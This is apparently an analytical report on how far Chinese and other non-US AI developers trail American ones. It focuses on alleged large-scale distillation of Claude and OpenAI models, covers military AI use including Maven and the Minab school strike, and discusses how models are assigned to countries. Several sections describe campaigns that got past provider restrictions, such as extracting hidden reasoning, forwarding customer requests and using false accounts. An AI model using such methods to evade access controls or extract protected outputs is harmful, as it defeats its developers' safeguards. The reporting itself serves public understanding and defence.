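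Some of the traffic came from the Chinese companies' customers. According to Infobae, Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and returned the answers as if Kimi had written them. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* treats all 23 million of Moonshot's exchanges as forwarded requests. That is probably wrong, because at the rate Infobae reports, Moonshot would have forwarded fewer than 3 million in three months. Anthropic says DeepSeek also forwarded requests, from users who reached its models through certain third-party tools. If these accounts are right, someone testing a Chinese model through its developer's service may sometimes have been testing Claude. Evaluators who download the weights and run the model themselves avoid this problem.

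Anthropic is in a good position to know who was using Claude. In February it said it had traced accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it published only a description of this evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it can't see what they did with Claude's answers. The numbers are good evidence of large-scale collection, but they don't show how much any Chinese model improved as a result.

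The number of exchanges is a poor guide to a model's strength. Compared with Z.ai, Alibaba had more than 40 times as many exchanges and Moonshot had nearly seven times as many. Yet in August, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. The comparison is rough, because a long piece of reasoning is more useful for distillation than a short answer, and Anthropic's figures leave out exchanges with other American models.

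In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation, according to a Reuters report in The News. On 30 September it published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an attempt to extract hidden reasoning, which it calls protected reasoning. The activity began in early July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI believes people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the activity but isn't sure whether all the users belonged to one group, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful", and CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company offered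 no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* says OpenAI's allegations raise the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to develop Kimi K3. The dates make this unlikely for most of the activity OpenAI described. K3 came out on 16 July, eight days before the activity peaked, and the earlier activity was low in volume. Any reasoning extracted at the peak could only have helped later models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

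### The advisory from three US agencies

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies' report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), says the six companies had taken billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy.

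The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But billions of tokens is small by the standards of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. Distilled data matters more in post-training, which refines the pretrained model and needs far fewer examples. A few billion well-chosen tokens could make a large difference there, but the token count alone isn't enough to establish that they did.

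Some details in the advisory can't be right as written. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released both R1 and V3 by January 2025, while GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the two American models still came out after the period they give. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-3, which is far too old to explain a frontier model, and GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published.

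The most important claim about a recent model is that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. US officials had made the same accusation in July, according to The Standard's *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*. Because of its withdrawal in June, Fable 5 was available to the public for only about 18 days before K3 came out. This was enough time to collect millions of answers but too late for K3's pretraining, so Fable 5 could have contributed only to the last stage of training.

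Anthropic's report gives this claim little support. Anthropic (2026) says only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Infobae describes a case in which Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences too strong and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6. If this is the same case, Anthropic's report contains no example of Moonshot distilling Fable 5. The agencies may have other, unpublished evidence.

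### Normal use, breach of terms and illegality

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Anthropic calls the technique legitimate in itself.

Training a competing model on Claude's or GPT's outputs usually breaks the provider's terms, though OpenAI allows some exceptions and Anthropic can give permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers who reached it through resellers and false accounts broke that restriction too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI, an American company, had also used OpenAI's output to train its models.

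Breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime, and Reuters says that distillation isn't illegal. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that some of the conduct could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against such theft but made no firm commitment. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection, which suggests they find the distinction unclear too.

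### The replies and the rival explanation

Beijing says many AI companies use distillation, and it accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Moonshot denied in July that K3's gains came from distillation and credited original changes to the model's architecture. Those changes may well be real, because anyone with the weights can examine the architecture. But a company can improve its architecture and also distil, so the changes don't show whether Moonshot used distillation.

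Nathan Lambert of Interconnects gives the most detailed argument that distillation is not the major factor. His main example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built from the same base model as GLM-5.2 by extending its post-training. Z.ai says it used more computing power and more varied environments, simulated settings where a model practises tasks and is scored. Lambert argues that a developer can't simply distil these environments, or the systems needed to run them at scale. He also credits the fast releases discussed earlier and skilled staff with close ties to Tsinghua University. Chinese developers may be buying many of the same environments as their American rivals, often from American data companies, though he is unsure how large this trade is.

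Lambert is probably right that copying answers can't explain GLM-5.3 by itself. But reinforcement learning and distillation can overlap, because a teacher model can write the tasks and grade the attempts. Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 at about the time when, according to Anthropic, it was extracting reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 for its GLM models. Lambert wrote before Anthropic published that account. His main example is therefore consistent with both the reinforcement learning explanation and the distillation one.

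Reuters reported a similar disagreement. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

These are judgements. To measure distillation's contribution directly, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs, then compare the results. For the leading Chinese models, only their developers could do this, and they have little reason to publish the results. Outsiders could run a smaller version of this experiment by fine-tuning an open base model both ways, but it wouldn't show what Moonshot or Z.ai did.

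### Tests that could separate the explanations

A distilled model should be weak on questions its teacher refuses to answer. The Decoder applied this idea to Kimi K3, which did far worse than American models on a hacking test despite strong general scores. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so data collected from Claude would contain few good answers to them. The American models were tested with the filters off, so they showed abilities that a distiller could hardly have reached.

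GLM-5.3 is a counterexample because it nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building attacks, even though Z.ai had reportedly given up on extracting Fable's hacking abilities. GLM-5.3 may have learned something from Opus 4.6, but its result fits Lambert's explanation better. K3's weakness could simply mean that Moonshot hadn't trained it much on hacking.

Poor results on unfamiliar tasks are weaker evidence, because tuning to benchmarks or difficulty with long tasks would produce them too.

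People also point to Chinese models that introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. A model could pick this up from conversations that people have posted online, without its developer querying the American model. And if Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude, as Anthropic says, a reply in which "Kimi" called itself Claude might have come from Claude. Joachim Schaeffer, who helped to study how hidden reasoning can leak, told The Stack that the behaviour he saw in Chinese models was consistent with distillation but didn't prove it.

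Better evidence would come from abilities that no available teacher model had. If a Chinese model repeatedly led on new, private tests, imitation couldn't be the whole explanation. Researchers could also check whether Chinese progress slows when American companies make their models harder to distil.

### American defences and the record since autumn

Anthropic looks for the patterns that distillation leaves in its traffic, such as thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts. It also shares what it finds with other developers and checks some groups of customers more strictly. OpenAI closed a route for recovering hidden reasoning and now holds back text that might expose it. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the three agencies recommend that providers go further by limiting the depth of reasoning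 shown to suspected distillers, or by switching those users to weaker models without telling them.

Secret measures against distillation can also affect innocent users. Xataka reports that Anthropic quietly began looking for signs such as Chinese time zones in March, and withdrew the system after a researcher discovered it and critics objected. If a company secretly switched suspected distillers to weaker models, any Chinese evaluator whose test traffic looked like distillation would underestimate the American model.

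The defences show some signs of working. According to Reuters' sources in The Business Times, they have delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and slowed Moonshot. The best Chinese score on the Artificial Analysis index rose by only one point between late October and early December, which is consistent with a slowdown, though six weeks is a short time.

Chip shortages could cause the same slowdown. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation should first delay intermediate releases, which depend on post-training, while limits on computing power should delay the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. So far, the intermediate releases have kept coming. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, on 23 November, but GLM-5.5, its much larger new flagship, is late. By Chan's reasoning, chip shortages are a more likely cause than defences against distillation,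 though the new chip rule can't explain all of the delay. MiniMax also released a very large new flagship, M4, in December, although the agencies had named the company in September.

Moonshot's response is better evidence that American outputs are useful to it. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to distil, the company began distilling Google's and Meta's instead, according to a person familiar with its operations. It would have had little reason to switch if the data made no difference. The switch also makes any slowdown harder to interpret, because Moonshot is still distilling American models.

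## Finding out about military and intelligence uses

The estimates so far describe commercial AI. Armed forces and intelligence services may have better or worse AI than companies sell, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Some programmes are classified. In others, a supplier adapts a commercial model for military work, so the public model's test scores apply only roughly.

A military can also buy good models and get little use out of them. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an American official who pays for Claude at home and reports doing in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform offers frontier models too, but the official could not use it to build agents or connect it to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that the American lead in models doesn't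 automatically carry over to the armed forces.

### What the Chinese military asks for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), post many of their planned purchases online so that companies can bid. These notices are probably the best open source on the PLA's use of AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied them for years. CSET's 2021 report *Harnessed Lightning* covered nearly 350 contracts. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. They found these with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals.

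The PLA wanted software to combine data from many sensors, help commanders choose targets, and predict political events from news and social media. Many requests were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a tool to test encryption methods, apparently including one that the Japanese government stopped using in 2013, so the PLA may hope to read old intercepted messages. Most projects had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system.

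The collection contains no classified documents. The PLA seems to use public notices partly to reach companies it hasn't worked with before, so the sample probably leans towards experiments and away from what its established suppliers build in secret. The notices show only what the PLA wanted, and Probasco and colleagues don't know which projects produced a working system. Other researchers can't easily check the findings, because the notices are no longer online and the CSET team doesn't cite them individually.

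Award notices at least show that the PLA chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* used 2,857 of them from the same two years, less than a third of the number of requests. Requests and awards may not match one to one, but many requests probably never led to a published award. Of the 1,560 organisations that won a contract, only 338 won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA still led among the winners.

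### DeepSeek in the notices

CSET's data end just before DeepSeek released R1. The main source for 2025 is Cheung and Lau's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. They found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. Reuters counted only about a dozen such tenders that year, according to Taiwan News. Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters could not verify all of the tenders Jamestown had seen. Both numbers are tiny for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, though most of those notices presumably have nothing to do with AI.

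The PLA was still asking for DeepSeek in 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a report by two US House committees. In January, the PLA sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. In a notice of 10 July, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, and asked for support for "intelligent attack". The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, and they had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company. But they did not say what the visitors discussed, so the visits are much weaker evidence than a purchase notice.

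Chinese military researchers also publish papers and patents, and some of the papers are unreliable about the AI models they discuss. Cheung and Lau cite one that puts DeepSeek's model at about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Experts at a PLA academy consider R1 too large for small drones and prefer the "more compact" V3, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the full versions are the same size. The experts may have meant smaller versions.

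The complaints in these papers are more informative, because military engineers have little reason to invent faults in a system their institutions favour. For example, V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and evaluators at defence research institutes criticised tests that used too few samples.

NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, indicates the scale of some of this work. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model to run inside military networks. This is small-scale distillation from a model that was about three years old when the paper came out in 2025.

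Patents are even weaker evidence. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records in October 2025 and could not establish whether all the products described in them existed, according to The Jerusalem Post. Careful analysts therefore state how confident they are in their conclusions, though headlines often leave this out. In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) concludes that the PLA has "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work, and that the PLA and China's defence industry have "very likely" used foreign models to develop such tools.

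It is even harder to establish how well Chinese officers would use such systems. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations in Japan, analysed more than 145,000 texts from the PLA's official newspaper. tportal's *Nešto se čudno događa u vrhu kineske vojske* ("Something strange is happening at the top of the Chinese military") reports that as the newspaper's coverage of AI became more enthusiastic, its articles stressed more often that humans must decide. These texts show what officers are supposed to say, which is not evidence of what they do. Lim also argues that Xi Jinping may be counting on AI to make up for a command structure weakened by his purges. Only about a fifth of key leadership posts have permanent holders. Lim adds that the purges could corrupt the data the AI relies on.

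### What American agencies say about China

In its annual report to Congress on China's military, published in December 2025, the Pentagon wrote that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap in language models during 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Newer public tests are a better guide to these commercial and academic sectors. On military use, the Pentagon thought China was still developing the concepts and capabilities for "intelligentized" warfare, or fully integrating AI into its forces, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

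The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the same Pentagon report links smuggled American chips to possible military projects at DeepSeek and Huawei. Procurement records give this some support. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, and for DeepSeek models that the company had trained on American hardware. In Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, CSET researchers conclude that access to such chips would help the PLA develop and deploy AI.

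US intelligence agencies say more about China's aims than its abilities. Their 2026 threat assessment describes a coordinated national strategy by China to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. In April, General Adams of the Defense Intelligence Agency listed AI among the PLA's main areas of weapons work. He also said Chinese leaders remained unsure whether their forces were ready to take Taiwan, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The agencies have secret sources, so their judgements deserve some weight, but outsiders can't tell how much of their evidence is secret and how much comes from the same notices and papers that CSET reads.

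### Maven and the war on Iran

More is public about the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence and choosing targets. It grew out of a 2017 project to analyse drone video, and the data company Palantir built it under a $1.3 billion contract. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. It also reports that Claude, inside Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. According to the Pentagon's own data, Maven identified objects correctly only about 60% of the time.

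The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. These numbers don't show how much AI contributed. Palantir's chief technology officer said American forces did more than twice as much per day with far fewer analysts, but his company sells the system. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*, which reports his remarks, notes that Central Command had not detailed the role of commercial AI.

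Some of the speed came from earlier preparation. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites came from lists that Central Command had compiled over decades. The speed did not bring victory, and nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success.

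Outsiders can't establish when Maven stopped using Claude. In February, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago". But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people who said in October that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Several sources said Claude was embedded in Maven. The accounts may be partly compatible, because Michael said the department as a whole was only 90% switched over, so Claude could have remained in use outside Maven. The Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use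 of Anthropic AI*.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. UN and Iranian officials had earlier given figures of 168 or more.

Outsiders learned a good deal about the strike without secret information. Amnesty International used satellite images to show that a wall had separated the school from a Revolutionary Guard compound since sometime between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found the school's website. Weapons analysts identified missile fragments as parts of an American Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

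The public has had to rely on anonymous officials to learn what role AI played. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. In September, officials told Bloomberg that an unpublished Pentagon inquiry had found several causes, including old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and too much reliance on AI. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Maven then helped cut target preparation from hours to minutes, and some personnel expected it to flag outdated information. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence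 its software was at fault.

These accounts are compatible. People left bad data in the system, and others trusted the software to catch it. None of the reporting establishes that AI chose the school. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Manson and Chang, in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*, that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, because Anthropic has no access to that information. He thought a human had made the final decision, as the company's principle requires, but he could not have confirmed this without access.

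### What outsiders can check

| Claim | What open sources can show |
|---|---|
| A military wants a certain system | Often a procurement notice, if someone saves it in time |
| A company won the contract | Sometimes an award notice |
| A military used the system in a war | Official statements and leaks, with few details |
| A strike hit a civilian building | Satellite images, weapon fragments and local websites |
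| AI influenced a particular strike | Very little without the military's own records |
| AI made strikes more accurate | Sometimes casualty records from before and after |
| A military has a secret frontier model | Almost nothing direct |

Casualty records can be useful even when outsiders don't know how a system works. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased. This doesn't prove that Maven caused the increase, because other things about the campaign may also have changed. But Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced the harm. The military itself may not know whether it did. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that nobody can say whether the tools help without assessing the effects of operations that involve AI.

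Secrecy encourages planners on each side to assume the worst. Americans can read thousands of Chinese requests but can't learn which projects failed, so it is safer to prepare as if many had worked. Probasco and colleagues recommend investing in deception and other defences against Chinese sensors, although they don't know how well those sensors perform. Chinese planners know that the United States struck 1,000 targets in a day, but not how many came from old lists or were mistakes. Amodei defends military AI partly on the grounds that China and Russia could use it against Taiwan and Ukraine. If both countries build more military AI for this kind of reason and keep the results secret, each will have more reason to fear the other.

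The PLA's plans for AI could make such misjudgements more dangerous. Probasco and colleagues warn that if China comes to rely on AI to interpret world events from news and social media, the United States may have to find new ways to signal its intentions in a crisis. Such a system would also process companies' and officials' exaggerated claims about American military AI.

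## Placing countries other than the United States and China

No country other than the United States and China has a developer that clearly belongs to it and competes at the frontier. Below the frontier, other countries' models are harder to compare than American and Chinese ones, because it is often unclear which country a model belongs to and many models have few independent test results.

### Which country a model belongs to

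A developer can have its headquarters in one country, its researchers in another and its chips in a third. The most important example is Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. It has its head office in London, large teams in California and an American parent company. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

Epoch AI doesn't assign models to countries consistently. It writes that every frontier model since 2023 was developed in the United States, but it lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under both the United States and Britain. That model had the highest ECI score in the world for 23 days in late 2025, so if DeepMind counts as British, Britain shared first place during that time.

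Britain's rank depends almost entirely on this choice:

| Rule | Result for Britain |
|---|---|
| A model counts for every country linked to its developer | Third on the ECI in August 2026, with Gemini 3.7 Flash at 157.1, just behind China's 157.3 |
| A model counts only for the parent company's home country | Fourth on the ECI, with a 2023 model from Stability AI at 116.8, behind France's 142.5 |
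| A model counts for any country where one of its authors works | One notable model in 2025, level with France and Canada |
| Countries split each model equally | Half of the training compute of each DeepMind model that has an estimate |

The first two rows use Epoch AI's scores, which leave out many countries. With DeepMind included, Britain was ahead of China until Kimi K3 came out in July.

The third row shows Stanford HAI's count. The same report credits Google, including DeepMind, with 12 notable models in 2025. If all 12 had counted for Britain, Britain would have ranked third, ahead of South Korea with five. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) also assigns systems to countries based on where researchers work.

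The writer Poleg uses the fourth rule to avoid counting the same computing power twice, and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. But he can count only models with compute estimates. Gemini 3 Pro and France's Mistral Medium 3 had none in Epoch AI's data from late 2025, so they added nothing to the totals for Britain and France.

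For most purposes, it is best to assign a model to the country where the people who could decide to release it, restrict it or stop developing it are based. Gemini is therefore American, because Google's management in California has that power. For studying where AI talent is, counting researchers works better, and by that measure DeepMind makes Britain one of the most important countries in AI.

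Company deals can also change which country a model counts for. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI systems to businesses, has made a deal with Aleph Alpha of Germany. A model they build together could count for Canada, Germany or both.

### How far behind Mistral is

Mistral AI, based in Paris, is the leading developer that is clearly European. Its models are an example of how to estimate a lag from very few results.

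Mistral released Medium 3 on 7 May 2025. In Epoch AI's data from the end of that year, it scored 134.9 on the ECI (Epoch's general capability score). American models first passed that level on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so Medium 3 was about eight months behind. But the score's 90% confidence interval ran from 124.9 to 136.5. GPT-4 had passed the bottom of that range in March 2023, so the lag could have been as long as 26 months.

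| Model and data | ECI score (90% interval) | Lag | Longest lag within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium 3, data from late 2025 | 134.9 (124.9 to 136.5) | 8 months | 26 months |
| Medium 3, data from September 2026 | 135.3 (132.0 to 136.5) | 8 months | 8 months |
| Medium 3.5, data from September 2026 | 142.5 (139.7 to 145.3) | 16 months | 16 months |

The newer data removes most of the uncertainty about Medium 3's lag. The best American score rose from 130.0 to 136.6 on one day in September 2024, and Medium 3's whole interval now falls between those two scores. The lag is therefore eight months at either end of the interval. The American scores also have margins of error, so the lag is less exact than it looks.

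Mistral's Medium 3.5, released on 28 April 2026, was further behind. OpenAI's o1, which scored only 0.2 points higher, came out in December 2024, 16 months earlier. If a difference of less than one point counts as a tie, as in Epoch's study of the Chinese lag, Medium 3.5 was 13 months behind. By either measure, Mistral's lag had grown considerably, at least for its mid-sized models. Its larger model from late 2025, Large 3, has no ECI score.

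Mistral released its newest flagship, Large 4, on 6 October 2026, after Epoch's data ends. The model has about a trillion parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that it scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China. At least five open Chinese models scored higher. One of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, is about the same size and scored 46. It cost $0.13 per task, compared with $1.13 for Large 4 at list price.

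Models that appear on both indexes allow a rough estimate of Large 4's ECI score. DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro scored 36 on the same version of the Artificial Analysis index and 155.2 on the ECI, while Kimi K3 scored 44 and 157.3. Large 4's Artificial Analysis score is about a third of the way from V4 Pro's score to K3's, which suggests an ECI of about 156. An American model first passed that level on 5 February 2026, eight months before Large 4 came out. Given the margins of error on the two Chinese models' scores, the lag could be from five and a half to ten months.

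This estimate assumes that Large 4 would do about as well on Epoch's benchmarks as on Artificial Analysis'. If so, Mistral has recovered much of the ground it lost with Medium 3.5. It still trails the Chinese developers, and the frontier has advanced since October. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page gives Large 4 a score of 26 on version 5.0.1, 21 points below the best Chinese models and 39 below Claude Fable 5.2.

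Mistral's own comparisons are more favorable. It says Large 4's 82% on a test of finding and fixing software flaws is the highest score of any model. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1% on that test, but Tom's Hardware notes that both declined some of the tasks in this group of security tests. On another test in the group, Large 4 scored 16% and GPT-6 Astra 37%. The 82% score is useful to a security team that needs a model willing to do the work, but it doesn't show that Mistral leads in ability.

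Large 4 does seem to have strengths. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* found it wrote French well but was weaker than its rivals at code and analysis. The article also reports that Large 4 scored 16% on a legal benchmark, against 5% for GPT-6 Astra. On the general index, however, Large 4 only matches GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model whose output costs about an eighth as much.

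### South Korea's claim to third place

South Korea has more competitive developers than France, though its best model is probably weaker. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis called the country a clear third in AI, according to Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026). Four of its companies had models that scored above 30 on the version of the index then in use:

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Score |
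|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 314 billion | 47 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | Not given | 42 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 692 billion | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion | 31 |

The two start-ups' models beat those of the two much larger companies, and the smallest of the three models with a known size scored highest. LG's newest model came last of the four, even though LG built four of the five South Korean models on Stanford HAI's list of notable models for 2025.

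The scores of South Korea's Motif 3 (47) and France's Mistral Large 4 (38) can't be compared, because Artificial Analysis changed its index in between. Kimi K3's score, for example, fell from 60 to 44 over the same period. In October the firm called Large 4 the best model from outside the United States and China, which implies that it ranked Motif 3 lower. South Korea therefore lost third place to France within six weeks if the ranking is by best single model, but probably still holds it if the ranking is by which country has the most competitive developers.

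Motif 3 seems to have been about a year behind the United States. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 in June on a slightly earlier version of the test, and a change of graders in August added two or three points to other models' scores. That puts Motif 3 roughly level with V4 Pro, which is close to GPT-5, released in August 2025. This indirect comparison is weaker evidence than a direct test, and Motif 3 has no ECI score to check it against.

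South Korean officials have made larger claims. Kim (2026), in *AAII*, quotes Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential adviser on AI, as saying the country had overtaken the United States in open-weight models. Even if he is right, that comparison leaves out nearly all the best American models, which are closed. Money Today gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 63 when comparing it with the Korean models, but that was the score of the much newer Claude Opus 5.

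South Korea's sovereign AI programme, in which the government supports models that domestic companies build and control, contributed a lot to these models. Companies compete for scarce chips, and the government drops some companies after each round. In the second round, benchmarks counted for 40% of the score, expert reviews for 35% and user feedback for 25%. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in August that the competition couldn't continue in its present form, and promised more chips and data in 2027 for an attempt at a frontier model.

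### Other developers, and models built on foreign ones

Far fewer public test results are available for other countries than for the United States and China. Epoch AI's ECI data to August 2026 includes no developer from South Korea, Canada, Japan, India, Saudi Arabia or Russia.

- **Canada.** Cohere's main models are the Command A+ series, which companies can run on their own systems. Axios describes Cohere as a direct competitor of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for business customers. That describes its market and doesn't show that its models are equally good.
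- **United Arab Emirates.** The state-funded Technology Innovation Institute builds the Falcon models. The best one on the ECI, from September 2023, scores 111.7, and the newest one there dates from May 2024. Axios counts the country's newer models as top-tier.
- **Germany.** CEPA's *Who Is Winning the AI Race?* rates Soofi, a model built by the Fraunhofer research organisation, as mid-tier at best, along with Mistral's models.
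- **Japan, India, Saudi Arabia and Russia.** All four have developers of large language models, including Preferred Networks in Japan, Sarvam in India, Humain in Saudi Arabia, and Sber and Yandex in Russia.

Artificial Analysis' October statement gives a rough upper limit for these countries. Any of their models that the firm had tested must have scored below 38, Large 4's score, but the firm may not have tested them all.

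Some national models are built on models from other countries. A developer can download one, train it further on local languages or specialised tasks, and release it under a new name. In 2025, Sarvam built Sarvam-M on a small Mistral model, and a university in Abu Dhabi built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen. Stability AI's 2023 model, which places Britain fourth when DeepMind is excluded, is a version of Meta's Llama 2. It came out two days after Llama 2 and scores three points higher on the ECI.

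Most of an adapted model's ability comes from the original developer's pretraining, so a high score is poor evidence that the adapted model's country could train a similar one from scratch. Epoch AI's database has a field for the original model, filled in for 709 of its 3,731 entries, but benchmark rankings usually omit this information. If a developer publishes an adapted model's weights, outsiders can often detect an undeclared original by comparing the two models' layers and parameters.

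Adaptation is often the sensible choice. It costs a small fraction of training from scratch, and a hospital or ministry may care more about how well a model handles Hindi or Arabic than about who pretrained it. But it leaves a country dependent on foreign developers continuing to publish weights, and some Chinese companies have already begun to withhold theirs. Mistral and the South Korean companies could keep improving their own models if others stopped publishing.

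South Korea's programme tries to exclude this kind of dependence. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from it, partly because Naver's entry used a component from Qwen to process images. France's Mistral trains its own models, but according to Artificial Analysis it also offers Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so a Mistral customer may be using a Chinese model.

### Computing power and plans

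Epoch AI estimates from customs records that countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the world's AI computing power, but they don't control all of it. American cloud companies own many of the data centres in Europe, and Chinese developers rent chips in South-East Asia.

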